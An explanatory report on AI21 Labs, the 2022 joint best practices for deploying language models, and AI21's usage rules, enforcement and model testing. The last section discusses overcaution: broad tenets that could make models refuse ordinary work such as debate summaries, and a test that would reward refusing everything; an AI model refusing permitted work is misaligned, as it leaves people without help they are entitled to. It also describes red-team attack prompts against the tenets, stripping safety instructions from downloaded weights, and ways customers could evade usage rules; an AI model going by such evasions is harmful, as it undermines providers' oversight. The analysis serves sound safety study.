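# AI21 Labs' responsible-use policies and the 2022 joint best practices for deploying language models

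## AI21 Labs, its models and the June 2022 joint statement

AI21 Labs is an Israeli artificial intelligence company. Yoav Shoham, Ori Goshen and Amnon Shashua founded it in 2017 to build large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and can write, summarise, classify and answer questions. On 2 June 2022 AI21 and two competitors, OpenAI and Cohere, published the "Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment", a short list of principles for companies that offer such models to others. Cohere published it as *Best Practices for Deploying Language Models* (2022), with an estimated reading time of four minutes.

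Shoham had led Stanford University's AI laboratory and Shashua had founded Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, according to Ynetnews' *Amnon Shashua’s AI firm cuts over 60% of staff*. Goshen had started Crowdx, a telecommunications analytics firm, according to Contrary Research. Investors eventually put about $336 million into the company. Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* reports that a 2023 funding round valued it at $1.4 billion.

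### API access and open weights

AI21 released its first large model, Jurassic-1, in 2021. Its largest version had 178 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, according to LabIndex's *AI21 Labs*. Jurassic-2 followed in 2023. Businesses built on it through AI21 Studio, the company's developer platform, according to a World Economic Forum profile. A customer's program sent text over the internet to a model run by AI21 and got text back. This arrangement, called API (application programming interface) access, routes every exchange through the provider, so AI21 could inspect requests, slow a customer down, block an answer or close an account.

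In 2024 AI21 changed both the design of its models and the terms on which it released them. Its next model family, Jamba, combines Transformer and Mamba layers. Transformer layers compare each piece of a text with the other pieces, which takes a lot of memory when the text is long. Mamba layers keep a running summary instead, which takes much less. AI21 also released Jamba's weights (its trained parameters), so anyone could download the model and run it on their own machines.

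AI21 advertises private deployment as a benefit to customers with confidential data. It brings "zero data visibility for the model vendor", according to AI21 Labs' *Jamba*, the documentation page for the model family. On the same page, AI21 requires every Jamba user to comply with its usage guidelines, which list what applications may and may not do. These guidelines are hard to enforce under private deployment because a vendor that sees no data cannot detect violations itself. If it learns of one some other way, it can complain or go to court, but it cannot turn the model off.

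AI21 Labs also used both routes at the same time, offering Jamba 1.6 and Jamba 1.7, both from 2025, through AI21 Studio and as downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Somebody whom AI21 had banned from the Studio could therefore still download the same model from Hugging Face. The downloaded weights retain any restraint the developer trained into them, but a user who has the weights can train the model further.

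### AI21 in 2026

On 18 May 2026 AI21 told its employees that it would shrink from about 180 people to around 70. It would stop selling its models on their own and focus entirely on Maestro, a system for tuning AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps). According to Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*, Maestro estimates the cost and likelihood of success of each combination of models and tools, then runs simulations to pick the best one. In a statement quoted in Globes' *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*, AI21 said the models "are not a sufficient source of income on their own".

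Takeover talks with the cloud company Nebius ended at the same time, and the two firms signed a commercial agreement. People familiar with the deal told Calcalist that Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for AI21's engineering team (*After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers*), but AI21 said that it had not sold the company and that Nebius would build Maestro into its cloud services. AI Engineer's company profile *AI21 Labs*, last checked in August, describes the arrangement as technology licensing and reports that both firms deny a sale.

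In July, Shashua told AI21 that he intended to leave the company and its board. In November, Asaf Gilad interviewed the two remaining founders, Shoham and Goshen, for the Hebrew edition of Globes (Gilad, 2026, *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה*, "We went through five stages of grief in an hour"). By then the company had changed its business focus four times and had a new product, which Nvidia had welcomed.

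AI21 has said that it no longer sells its Jamba models as a standalone product. Newspaper reports differ on whether it is still developing them. Calcalist reported that AI21 had announced a halt to development, while Globes wrote that the remaining staff would continue improving the language models' algorithms. It seems most likely that AI21 maintains the models as part of Maestro but releases no new ones, in which case both reports could be true. The most recent versions, Jamba2 Mini and Jamba2 3B, date from January 2026.

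In September 2026, AI21's release notes gave no notice that sales had stopped, but their last entry was from December 2025 and they omitted Jamba2, so the company had probably just stopped updating them. Cloud resellers' retirement schedules are a better clue. Amazon marked both sizes of Jamba 1.5 as legacy models eight days after the layoffs and set 26 November 2026 as their end of life on its Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Microsoft had scheduled the same two models for retirement from Azure in August 2025 and suggested no replacement. These retirements do not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

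AI21 Labs announced that from August 2025 customers could also run models from the French company Mistral inside Maestro under AI21's own access key. The 2022 principles are meant for organisations "developing or deploying" language models, so they would still cover AI21 if it stopped training its own.

### Origins of the joint statement

All three signatories drew on their experience of running models behind an API. OpenAI had launched its API with GPT-3 in June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), by Miles Brundage and seven colleagues, describes what the company learned from it.

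OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation and malware. It stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, but their purposes were far more varied than it had expected, and included spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. Early on, OpenAI had capped the length of the model's outputs because it expected propagandists to want long articles, but a pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. Brundage and colleagues also admitted that OpenAI had taken longer to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them, and that it had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have because it thought of the model as a research artifact at the time.

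They added that they were discussing many of these problems with other companies that deployed language models. They did not name these companies, but the joint statement appeared three months later and addresses many of the same problems, so those conversations are a plausible source for it.

A more public call had come in 2021, when Alex Tamkin, a doctoral student at Stanford, and Deep Ganguli, of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an article that developers at the cutting edge "have a unique ability and responsibility to set norms" for others to follow. *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022), a report in the language-industry publication Slator, presents the joint statement as the next development. That order is correct, but it is unclear whether the article influenced the statement's drafters, since they cite nobody.

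The principles contain seven requests under three headings. The wording below comes from OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), which reproduces the full text. AI21 Labs has a page of the same title on its own site, with the same opening paragraphs.

### Prohibit misuse

First, providers should publish usage guidelines and terms of use that forbid material harm to individuals, communities and society, such as through spam, fraud or astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement). The guidelines should also name the fields where using a model needs extra scrutiny, and ban inappropriate high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics like race or religion.

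Anyone can check a provider's website to see whether it has published its rules. Judging whether the rules are good enough is harder, because the signatories do not define "material harm" and leave each provider to decide which fields need scrutiny. Two companies could publish very different lists and both claim to comply.

The second request is to build systems that enforce those guidelines. Here the drafters wrote that enforcement "may include" several measures, and the verb makes the list a menu from which a provider can choose:

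- rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time;
- content filtering, which blocks forbidden requests or answers;
- approval of an application before it goes live to the public;
- monitoring for anomalous activity;
- "other mitigations".

Outsiders can verify some of these measures, but not monitoring. Customers encounter rate limits and approval forms in normal use, and testers can send forbidden requests to see whether a filter catches them. Outsiders can learn little about a measure's purpose or effect from its presence alone. OpenAI said in March 2022 that its rate limits, which it had introduced to prevent spam, also helped customers control their spending, so a provider might well have rate limits for commercial reasons alone. The output caps show that even a real, visible restriction can be almost useless.

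This request is also the least suited to open weights. The joint statement says that its principles are based on experience with APIs and expresses the hope that they will be useful "regardless of release strategy". But each of the four named measures depends on the provider controlling the user's access to the model. A developer can ship a filter with downloadable weights, but the user can delete it.

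### Mitigate unintentional harm

The next two requests concern unintended harm. Providers should act in advance against harmful behaviour by their models, and the signatories list three practices: evaluating the model's limits comprehensively, reducing the sources of bias in the training text, and using techniques such as learning from human feedback. In learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

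Outsiders can test the results, and with open weights they can do so as often as they like without asking permission. They cannot see what the developer removed from the training text or which evaluations it ran unless the developer publishes that information. It was also unclear in 2022 what a "comprehensive" evaluation would contain. OpenAI had just complained that some existing test sets were too narrow, such as those covering only gender bias about occupations, while others lumped everything together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about what a model writes in free-form text.

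Under the joint statement, providers should then document known weaknesses, such as bias and the ability to produce insecure code. The reason given is that in some cases no amount of prevention can remove the potential for unintended harm, so users need to know about the remaining risks. The documentation should also include safety advice specific to the model and its uses.

Anyone can easily check whether such a document exists, but only the developer knows whether it covers all the weaknesses the developer is aware of, as the principle requires. An outside researcher who finds a flaw missing from the document has shown that it is incomplete, but not that the company knew about the flaw and so broke the principle.

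### Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders

The third heading contains the three vaguest requests. Providers should build teams with diverse backgrounds and solicit broad input, since models may otherwise reinforce biases or fail to work for some groups. The signatories give no example of how to do this and don't say how much would be enough. To check whether a company had done it, an outsider would need staffing figures and a record of whom the company consulted and what it changed as a result. The public rarely sees evidence of such consultation unless the company publishes it.

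The joint statement also says that providers should publicly disclose what they learn about safety and misuse, so that other companies can adopt good practices and improve on them. It again gives no example, though OpenAI's March 2022 post is an obvious one. If a company publishes no lessons, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned none or is keeping them to itself. OpenAI had said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents during 2022, which would have given outsiders firmer evidence than anecdotes, but the joint statement does not mention statistics.

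This request depends on the earlier one about enforcement. OpenAI learned about medical spam because the spammers were using its servers. A company that releases a model's weights can't see most of how the model is used, so it has much less to report.

The last request is to treat "all labor in the language model supply chain with respect". Language models depend on people who label text and review outputs, some of which is violent or obscene. Under this request, companies should have high standards for the working conditions of their own reviewers and hold outside vendors to well-specified standards, such as letting labelers opt out of a given task. The opt-out is the most concrete detail under this heading and the hardest to confirm from outside. Contracts with vendors are usually private, so evidence would have to come from workers, journalists or an auditor with access. OpenAI had itself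 described the mental health of people who label toxic data as an industry-wide challenge.

### Commitment and endorsement

The statement that OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 signed sets no deadlines or numerical thresholds, and it provides for no auditor or penalties. A company that waited until 2030 to publish a page of rules and set a rate limit could fairly claim to have met everything under the first heading. The three companies also do not pledge to follow the practices. They recommend them to "providers", a group that includes themselves, and hope that others "may learn from and adopt them".

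The companies' one promise about their own future conduct is to update the principles with the broader community. They expected the recommendations to "change significantly over time" because commercial uses of the models were so new. This promise is among the easiest parts of the document to check, because a reader only has to look for a revised version. But it has no deadline, so it is unclear when it would count as broken.

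OpenAI printed remarks from five other organisations beneath the text. They vary a good deal in what they support:

| Organisation | What its remark supports |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The practices as an important step in minimising harm from models that have "significant inherent safety issues" |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), through John Bansemer, director of its CyberAI Project | Efforts to reduce harm and to show users where they need to take extra care |
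| Google | Comprehensive analysis of models and training data, and the promotion of principles and documentation |
| Microsoft | Shared best practice across the industry, with academia, civil society and government involved |
| Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, through its director Percy Liang | A first step towards high-level principles "from the perspective of model developers" |

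Three of the five, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, are AI companies that the principles could apply to, but none of them committed to following them. Microsoft welcomed "this and other efforts", and Bansemer used nearly the same phrase. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also stated its support on its own website.

Liang, whom OpenAI had thanked for comments on its March post, was the only one of the five endorsers to add something like criticism to the praise. Liang wrote that much work remained and that academia, industry and civil society all needed more say in writing detailed norms, because "the legitimacy of the process" matters as well as the result. The three signatories were all developers, and no customer, labour group or civil-society campaigner was among the endorsers.

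## The rules AI21 sets for its customers and how it enforces them

AI21 publishes its main rules for customers on a single page, the *Usage Guidelines*. A developer who follows them and the terms of service may launch an application to the public "without any additional approval". AI21 reserves the right to limit or suspend access if it believes a customer has broken the rules.

### The usage guidelines

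AI21 outright bans using AI21 Studio for illegal activities, harassment, intimidation, fraud or spam, or to spread misinformation, promote self-harm, glorify violent events or incite violence. Its examples of illegal activities include hate speech and gambling, but both are partly legal in many countries, so it is unclear whether a licensed casino could be a customer.

The misinformation ban is also broad. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found that some ban only verifiable disinformation meant to cause harm, while AI21 bans all misinformation. Fraudsters and spammers can get around bans like these with innocent-looking requests. An advertisement for a fake medicine reads much like one for a real medicine, and a provider may detect the fraud only from the volume of requests or a victim's complaint.

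AI21 also bars customers from posting text from AI21 Studio to a public website or platform where more than 100 people might see it, unless a human is involved. For example, AI21 says a bot in a team's seven-person Slack channel is fine, but a Twitter bot is not unless a human checks each tweet. A customer service bot may talk to any number of people, as long as it talks to each separately.

AI21 doesn't give a reason for this rule, but the obvious risk is that an operator could use a model to flood a public forum with comments at almost no cost. Requiring a person to check each post makes that much more expensive. Only four of the other 29 developers in Klyman's sample had a similar ban, and one of them was Cohere, AI21's co-signatory. AI21 doesn't define a check, so one employee could approve several hundred posts with a few clicks. An operator could also get around the rule by spreading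 its posts over many groups of fewer than 100 people.

AI21 also forbids customers from leading the first human who sees a generated text to believe that a human wrote it. This protects people from being deceived by a chatbot, but it does little for later readers. Users of a copywriting tool must know that a machine wrote the draft, but they are then free to present it as their own. Someone who wants to pass off machine text as human therefore hardly needs to evade the rule, since they only have to read the text first.

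Once more than 100 people a month use an application, its developer must give them a way to report harmful text, such as a "flag as inappropriate" button. The developer should also monitor and respond to the reports. AI21 acknowledges that its models may produce biased or offensive text, and users will often be the first to see it. A developer could appear to comply by adding a button but ignoring the reports. The guidelines don't require developers to forward reports to AI21, so AI21 might never hear of a fault that users of several applications had flagged.

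Each request to the model must contain at least 60 characters, or about ten words, written by the developer rather than the user. This text should make the model perform the function the developer wants. The rule seems to be aimed at applications that resell raw access to the model, which would let people without an AI21 account use it for anything. A developer can easily satisfy it without restricting users at all, for example with the 62-character prompt "You are a helpful assistant. Answer the user's question below."

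The last two rules are about discrimination. Customers may not use AI21 Studio for automated decisions that could deny people benefits, refuse them a service or otherwise seriously harm them on the basis of protected characteristics. They also may not use it to classify or profile people by such characteristics. AI21 gives racial or ethnic background, religion, political views and private health data as examples. A model could reproduce prejudices from its training text across thousands of job or loan applications.

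Both rules are hard to police. A model can discriminate without any mention of race or religion, because names and postcodes often reveal them, and a lender might not know that the model was using them this way. A company could also have a human accept every recommendation at the end of the process, and then argue that the decision was not automated.

### The guidelines in 2024 and 2026

Microsoft hosts a copy of the page from 8 August 2024, when its title was *Responsible use*. That version already had all of the rules above, with the same thresholds. By August 2026 AI21 had made only one substantive change, removing the 60-character rule's exception for custom models, which AI21 trains on a customer's own data.

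AI21 had also removed two sentences from the introduction. One told customers to check the guidelines periodically for updates, and the other gave safety@ai21.com as the address for questions and concerns. Losing the address matters more, because the page now has no contact for a developer who is unsure about a rule.

In those two years AI21 moved from selling models to selling a system for AI agents, but its guidelines are still mostly about text that people read. For example, they contain no specific rule for an agent that sends payments or deletes files.

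### A marketing tool that grows

Suppose that a developer builds a tool that writes marketing copy, tests it with 80 people, and later has 5,000 monthly users. The developer then wants the tool to post to social media by itself. Under the usage guidelines, the duties begin as follows:

| Stage | New duties |
|---|---|
| 80 beta users | Keep out the banned activities; tell users that a machine wrote the copy; supply 60 characters of each prompt; do not profile people or make harmful automated decisions by protected characteristics |
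| More than 100 monthly users | Add a way to report harmful text, monitor the reports and respond |
| 5,000 monthly users | None |
| Posting to social media | Have a human check each post, if more than 100 people might see it |

The developer never needs AI21's permission. Growing from 101 users to 5,000 adds no further duties, although a fault in the tool would then affect about fifty times as many people.

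The original plan for automatic posting fails because almost any public social media account could have more than 100 viewers. The developer could instead queue drafts for the marketer to approve. The marketer would then be the first human to read each post, and nobody would have to tell the public that a machine wrote it. If the tool posted by itself to a group of 80 people, the members would be the first readers and the developer would have to make sure they were not misled, which gives the small group more protection from deception than the large audience.

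### Launching without approval

OpenAI took a very different approach when it signed the joint statement, which lists application approval among the safeguards a provider may use. After OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its API (OpenAI, 2021), developers in supported countries could start experimenting immediately, but the company still reviewed applications before they went live. An application counted as live once it served more than five people, according to *Going live*, part of a Packt book on GPT-3. A developer who skipped the review could lose access without warning.

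OpenAI's review form asked developers who their users were, how much text they could enter and how the developer would reduce the risks. Developers also had to send a video of the application handling several inputs, including an irrelevant or inappropriate one. OpenAI said it would typically reply within two business days, but some developers waited much longer. One wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Sent In The Form For Application Approval Months Ago With No Response*, that they had been waiting almost two months. Another user replied that OpenAI had abolished the review a month earlier.

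The review ended in two steps, which OpenAI dates in the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026). From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer. OpenAI asked them to confirm on a new form that they complied with its policies and were sending it an ID for each end user. On 9 November, just over five months after the joint statement, OpenAI dropped registration and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. In March 2023, in *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, OpenAI explained that better automated monitoring had made the change possible.

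Prior approval lets a reviewer stop a harmful product before anybody uses it. It also helps honest developers who have misread the rules. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer liked the faster launches but worried about working on an application for months before discovering that it broke a rule. A review also gives the provider a description of each product, which makes it easier to notice when a customer's traffic doesn't match that description.

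But reviewers check an application only once, and the developer can change it the next day. People who intend to commit fraud can describe a harmless product on the form. Reviewers also look for the dangers they expect, and OpenAI had learned that much of the real misuse was of kinds it had not foreseen. Open access avoids the delays and costs much less to run, which matters for a company of AI21's size. However, the provider finds problems only after launch, so the approach depends on good monitoring.

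Open access with good monitoring seems the better default for something like a copywriting tool. It is harder to defend where a single mistake could do serious harm, and OpenAI has since brought back approval for some of those cases. From 20 November 2026, it requires prior approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses. It also requires approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, roughly the problem AI21's 60-character rule seems meant to solve. AI21's guidelines do not single out any use for approval.

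### The terms of service

The guidelines bind customers because AI21 incorporates them into its contract, the *AI21 Models Terms of Service* (2024), dated 4 November 2024. The contract also adds several restrictions that a developer would not find in the guidelines:

- Customers may not provide medical or financial advice, or do anything with a high risk of physical or economic harm.
- They may not generate content for electoral campaigns.
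- They may not use AI21's technology to build a competing product or to train any AI model.
- They may not make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person by relying on the model's output alone.

The last of these covers much of what the guidelines' rule on automated decisions leaves out, since it applies whether or not a protected characteristic is involved. Readers can easily miss a rule that is only in the contract, such as the ban on electoral content. Klyman, who analysed AI21's usage guidelines, did not include the company among the nine developers he counted as prohibiting political content, although the *AI21 Studio Terms of Service* (2023) already banned electoral content.

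The contract and the guidelines are difficult to reconcile on whether the model's output may be presented as human-written. The contract forbids customers from doing this, while the guidelines let users of a copywriting tool present the output as their own. The difference may be that the contract binds AI21's customer and the guidelines' example is about the customer's users, but that doesn't resolve the conflict for a marketing department that buys access directly, since it is both customer and user.

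The other conflict is over launching a product. Unless the customer's order or a signed addendum specifies a use, the contract limits output to "internal, non-production, and non-commercial use only". On a literal reading, the developer of the marketing tool could follow every guideline and still break the contract by selling the tool. AI21 may have meant business customers' orders to specify which uses are allowed, in which case the order is a kind of approval after all.

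Under the contract, AI21 may use log files to enforce the agreement, audit a customer's use and investigate content after a complaint. It can suspend a customer whose breach makes this necessary, and end the agreement if the customer fails to fix a material breach within 30 days. Customers must also cover AI21's losses if someone sues the company over their use of the service. Klyman argues that developers use acceptable use policies to shift responsibility for harm onto users, and this clause does so.

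The 2023 terms required customers to make reasonable efforts to reduce "the likelihood, severity, and scale of any societal harm" from their applications, and to tell AI21 about those efforts when it asked. The corresponding part of the 2024 terms has no similar requirement. The earlier requirement was vague, but it let AI21 ask what a customer was doing about safety before anything had gone wrong.

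### Rules for downloaded models

People who download Jamba's weights are bound by a different contract, the *Jamba Open Model License Agreement* (2024), which requires them to obey the law and an acceptable use policy. Anyone who passes on the model, or a product that uses it, must impose the same terms on the recipient. Companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue may not use the model commercially under this licence, and governments get no licence unless they request one from AI21. If a user breaks the terms, AI21 may end the agreement, and the user must then erase every copy.

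The agreement is less clear about which uses are banned. It doesn't list them, and its link for the acceptable use policy has the licence's name. AI21 requires all Jamba users to follow its usage guidelines, but it wrote those for "content generated by AI21 Studio", which doesn't describe text from a model running on a user's own computer.

AI21 cannot monitor or suspend these users, so it cannot tell whether an application has a reporting button or a 60-character prompt. AI21 asked people for their contact details before they could download Jamba 1.7. Those details might help it trace someone who misused the model, if that person gave a real name.

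Customers who pay for private deployment are a partial exception. Under the 2024 terms, AI21 may remotely uninstall its software from their systems once the agreement ends, though it would need a connection to those systems to do so.

Enforcing the licence in court against someone who has downloaded a model would also be difficult. Klyman notes that licences of this type rest on copyright, and that it is uncertain whether copyright covers model weights. He still expects most companies to comply to avoid legal risk, and most individuals have no interest in generating banned content. The licence is therefore likely to work best on users who pose little risk of misuse.

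One of AI21's newest models, Jamba2 Mini, is under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to the European Open Source AI Index. This standard open-source licence doesn't restrict use, so large companies and governments can use the model freely. AI21's general instruction to follow its usage guidelines probably carries little legal weight against someone who relies on that licence.

Cloud resellers fall in between. Microsoft's Azure page for the model, *AI21 Jamba 1.5 Mini*, repeats some of AI21's language about responsible use and refers users to its terms. But the traffic runs through the reseller, which has its own policies and sells models from many developers. Klyman found little evidence that such companies had built the tools to enforce each developer's rules.

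### Enforcement

Most of what AI21 has disclosed about enforcement comes from its answers to a Stanford CRFM questionnaire, published as the *AI21 Transparency Report*. AI21 reported that it uses automated checks, has people review severe or repeated violations, and issues warnings or suspensions after repeat violations. It did not explain what the checks look for, how many violations lead to a suspension, or whether a single severe violation is enough.

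AI21's description of its enforcement is weak evidence of what the company does, because it matches word for word the sample answer that Stanford printed with the question. The company may still work this way, since the sample describes a fairly ordinary process.

There is more reason to doubt another of AI21's answers to Stanford, that it restricts "adult or violent content that requires caution or additional review". The sample uses the same wording, and neither AI21's guidelines nor its 2024 terms have a category for adult content or a procedure for additional review.

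Users and researchers can report misuse by emailing safety@ai21.com or through AI21's trust website, and AI21 commits to acknowledge their report within 72 hours. It has set no deadline for investigating or fixing the problem, and it does not publish the results.

Outsiders who want to test the safeguards face a legal risk. Under the 2024 terms, customers may not run penetration tests or vulnerability scans, and they need written approval to publish performance data. AI21 told Stanford that it welcomes safety researchers but has no formal policy on disclosing flaws or on protecting good-faith researchers from legal action. A cautious researcher would ask for permission first, which lets AI21 choose who tests its safeguards.

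Customers can also arrange by contract for "Traceless Operations", under which AI21 keeps none of the text in the requests they mark, only metadata for billing. An automated check could still run while a request passed through AI21's servers, but if a complaint arrived later, a human reviewer would have no text to examine.

AI21 publishes no figures on violations, warnings or suspensions. It told Stanford that it raises any concerns with developers directly and does not publish them. Its policies and its answers on enforcement do not describe any case in which it acted against a customer, so they do not show how many accounts, if any, it has suspended. Such secrecy was common among the ten leading developers covered in Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). Only three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when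 enforcing them.

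## How AI21 trained, tested and documented its models' behaviour

AI21 measured bias in its models the year before it signed the joint statement, which lists bias among the weaknesses that providers should document. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues reported the results in *Jurassic-1*, the technical paper on the company's 2021 models. They used StereoSet, which tests how often a model favours a stereotyped completion of a text over an anti-stereotyped one. An unbiased model would favour the stereotype 50% of the time. The largest Jurassic-1 model did so 60.7% of the time, and the largest GPT-3 model 62.0%.

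Lieber and colleagues called their models "marginally less biased" than GPT-3 but warned that this result came from only one benchmark. On gender stereotypes within a single sentence, the largest Jurassic-1 model did worse than GPT-3, at 75.4% against 73.3%. They advised developers to design prompts carefully and filter suspect outputs, but gave no figures on toxicity and did not mention insecure code. When VentureBeat (*AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*) asked AI21 what it had done to reduce bias and toxicity, the company declined to comment.

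In 2024, AI21 gave a much blunter warning about its first Jamba model, a base model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or refuse harmful ones. In its *Model Card for Jamba*, AI21 told developers that the model had no safety moderation and that they should add guardrails. It added in the accompanying paper that nobody should use the model in production or with end users without further adaptation. Developers therefore knew which safeguards were missing, but not how often the model would produce biased or toxic text without them.

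*Jamba-1.5* (Jamba Team, 2024) reports two safety tests of Jamba 1.5, which AI21 did train to follow instructions. RealToxicity measures how toxic a model's continuations of a text are, and lower scores are better. The smaller model, Mini, scored 8.1 and Large scored 6.7. Google's Gemma-2 9B, the only competitor with a figure, scored 8.2. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Mini scored 54.1 and Large 58.3, roughly in line with similar models. Neither test covers bias or insecure code, the joint statement's two examples of weaknesses to document.

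AI21 repeated the two scores on Jamba 1.5's Hugging Face model card, which has no section on risks or limitations. Microsoft's Azure card for the Large model has a section called "Ethical Considerations and Limitations", in which AI21 wrote that it takes the risks "extremely seriously" but named no limitations of the model.

### The newest model card

The newest Jamba card, for Jamba2 Mini (January 2026), describes the training in some detail. AI21 started from Jamba 1.5's pre-training and added 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of selected text. It then trained the model on example answers, on preferences between answers and through several rounds of reinforcement learning. AI21 tested how well the model follows instructions and sticks to the documents a user supplies.

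The card contains nothing about bias, toxicity or misuse. Its sample code sets up an assistant that answers employees' questions about HR policy, where a biased answer could do real damage. The European Open Source AI Index also marked the card as incomplete, but because it lacked technical details.

AI21's documentation page for the Jamba family supplies some of the missing information. AI21 warns that Jamba's answers may contradict each other or contain seemingly random sentences, that it works best in English, and that it can perpetuate racial, religious and gender stereotypes. These warnings are useful, but they would apply to almost any language model, and AI21 gives no figures with them. The page also lists Jamba's knowledge cutoff as 22 August 2024 in one place but dates the training data to March 2024 in another, so AI21 has probably not revised the list of limitations for its newer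 models.

On a generous reading, AI21 has met the joint statement's request about bias, because it tells users the problem exists. Neither the documentation page nor the Jamba2 Mini card mentions insecure code.

### How the code of conduct works

AI21's most detailed work on its models' behaviour is a code of conduct. According to the company's *Building a Code of Conduct for Enterprise AI*, many customers had shown it their employee codes of conduct and asked for a model that followed them. AI21 wrote 60 rules, called tenets, and grouped them under four of the five principles for trustworthy AI published by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It wrote no tenets for the fifth, accountability, because it considers this the company's responsibility rather than the model's.

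Each tenet names a kind of request that the model should reject, such as one for content that encourages slavery, could be considered sexist, makes the model appear human, or seems to come from a doctor. AI21's researchers found that short rules about what to avoid worked best in training. In August 2024 the company promised to publish the full list. The published list has 59 tenets and omits one, on support for illegal activity, which appears only among the results.

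According to *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*, an article by an AI21 developer on the OECD's website, researchers at the AI safety company Haize Labs then generated 1,000 "attack prompts" for each tenet, or 60,000 in all, to try to make the models break the rules. One prompt, aimed at the tenet against claiming superiority over humans, asked the model to fill in the blanks in a boast about people's outdated methods.

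Another language model then judged the responses. In AI21's published template, the judge receives a response and a tenet and rates the violation from 1 (none) to 10 (extreme). A response that completed the boast scored 10. One that agreed that AI processes data faster than people, but said it lacks their creativity and intuition, scored 5. A refusal to suggest ways of manipulating people scored 1.

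AI21 used the responses that complied with its tenets as positive feedback in training. Human evaluators reviewed the ones that broke a tenet, and these became negative feedback in the next round. AI21 also told Stanford CRFM that its evaluators rate answers for problems such as bias, toxicity and conspiracy theories, write better versions of the poor ones, and compare each updated model with the previous one.

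Outsiders cannot tell how much this process changed or improved the released models. *Jamba-1.5* describes training on selected example answers and mentions the tenets only as something that "can be used" for training and testing. AI21 also published no scores from before the process began.

Finally, AI21 wrote a system instruction, about a page long, to go before every request. In it, AI21 summarises the tenets and tells the model to warn the user about a harmful request, ask for clarification, and refuse if the user still wants the same thing. Customers can edit the instruction to suit their own rules, which is much cheaper than retraining the model. People who run downloaded weights can also delete it, leaving the baseline behaviour.

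### Results

AI21 set a target mean of 6.000 for the trained models alone and 5.000 with the system instruction. Lower scores are better.

| Group of tenets | Number of tenets | Mini | Mini with instruction | Large | Large with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth and well-being | 20 | 5.571 | 5.143 | 6.134 | 5.122 |
| Human values and fairness | 16 | 5.318 | 4.920 | 5.693 | 4.916 |
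| Transparency and explainability | 9 | 5.951 | 5.676 | 6.152 | 5.671 |
| Robustness, security and safety | 15 | 5.123 | 4.767 | 5.682 | 4.771 |
| All tenets | 60 | 5.449 | 5.070 | 5.906 | 5.062 |

Both models met the baseline target and narrowly missed the stricter one. The system instruction helped Large about twice as much as Mini and removed nearly all of the difference between them.

The transparency tenets scored lowest as a group, at about 5.67 for both models even with the instruction. Most of them forbid the model to present itself as a person, for example by implying that it has a body or feelings. AI21 does not explain the result. One possible reason is that writing in a human voice is a normal part of fiction and role-play, so a helpful model will readily do it.

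AI21 said it accepted somewhat riskier baseline scores to protect the models' performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Some trade-off is plausible, since a model that refuses too readily is less useful. But AI21 published no MMLU scores for a more strictly trained version, so readers cannot tell how much a target of 4, for example, would have reduced performance.

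### What the scores measure

A mean of 5 could come from 1,000 mildly objectionable answers that each score 5, or from 556 perfect refusals and 444 extreme violations, so it does not show that the model refused half of the attacks. AI21 did not publish the distribution of scores, which would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to put the model in front of customers.

Scores also differed widely between tenets, which the averages don't show. With the system instruction, Large scored 4.916 on human values and fairness, which is within the target, but for one of the 16 tenets in that group it averaged 7.453 with the instruction and 8.041 without it.

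It is unclear whether refusals count towards the mean. AI21 wrote that the model either refuses a prompt or gives a response that the judges then score, which suggests that some refusals may have no score. If so, the averages understate how well the models behaved. The prompts were also deliberate attacks, and ordinary office requests would presumably lead to far fewer violations.

The judge is also a language model, so it may introduce errors by misreading a tenet or missing a subtle violation. The published judge template omits the original request, although an answer like "Yes, that's a good plan" can be harmless or terrible depending on the question. Some of AI21's other judge prompts may have included the request. AI21 did not report how often the judge agreed with human reviewers. The two misses, by 0.062 and 0.070, are probably too small to mean anything.

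AI21's article on the OECD site, *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*, gives a more favourable account, in which the scale ran from 0 to 10 and the process continued until no response scored above 5. That cannot be true of the models in the table, whose averages are above 5. The code of conduct is more credible on this point, since it includes the judge's template and reports a missed target.

A bigger problem is that the test only penalises models for saying too much. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score if the judge rated each refusal 1. This matters because many of the tenets are very broad. One requires the model to reject requests for content that "could be considered politically divisive", which could rule out a summary of an election debate. Another covers anything "accusatory or judgmental", which describes most formal complaints. MMLU would not reveal such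 overblocking, since it consists of exam questions rather than requests to write something controversial.

Customers can loosen the system instruction if it blocks too much, and AI21 expects them to adapt it. The broad tenets are therefore less of a problem for a newspaper or law firm with staff who can test the changes. Loosening the instruction does not help with refusals the model learned in training, which would need more training to remove.

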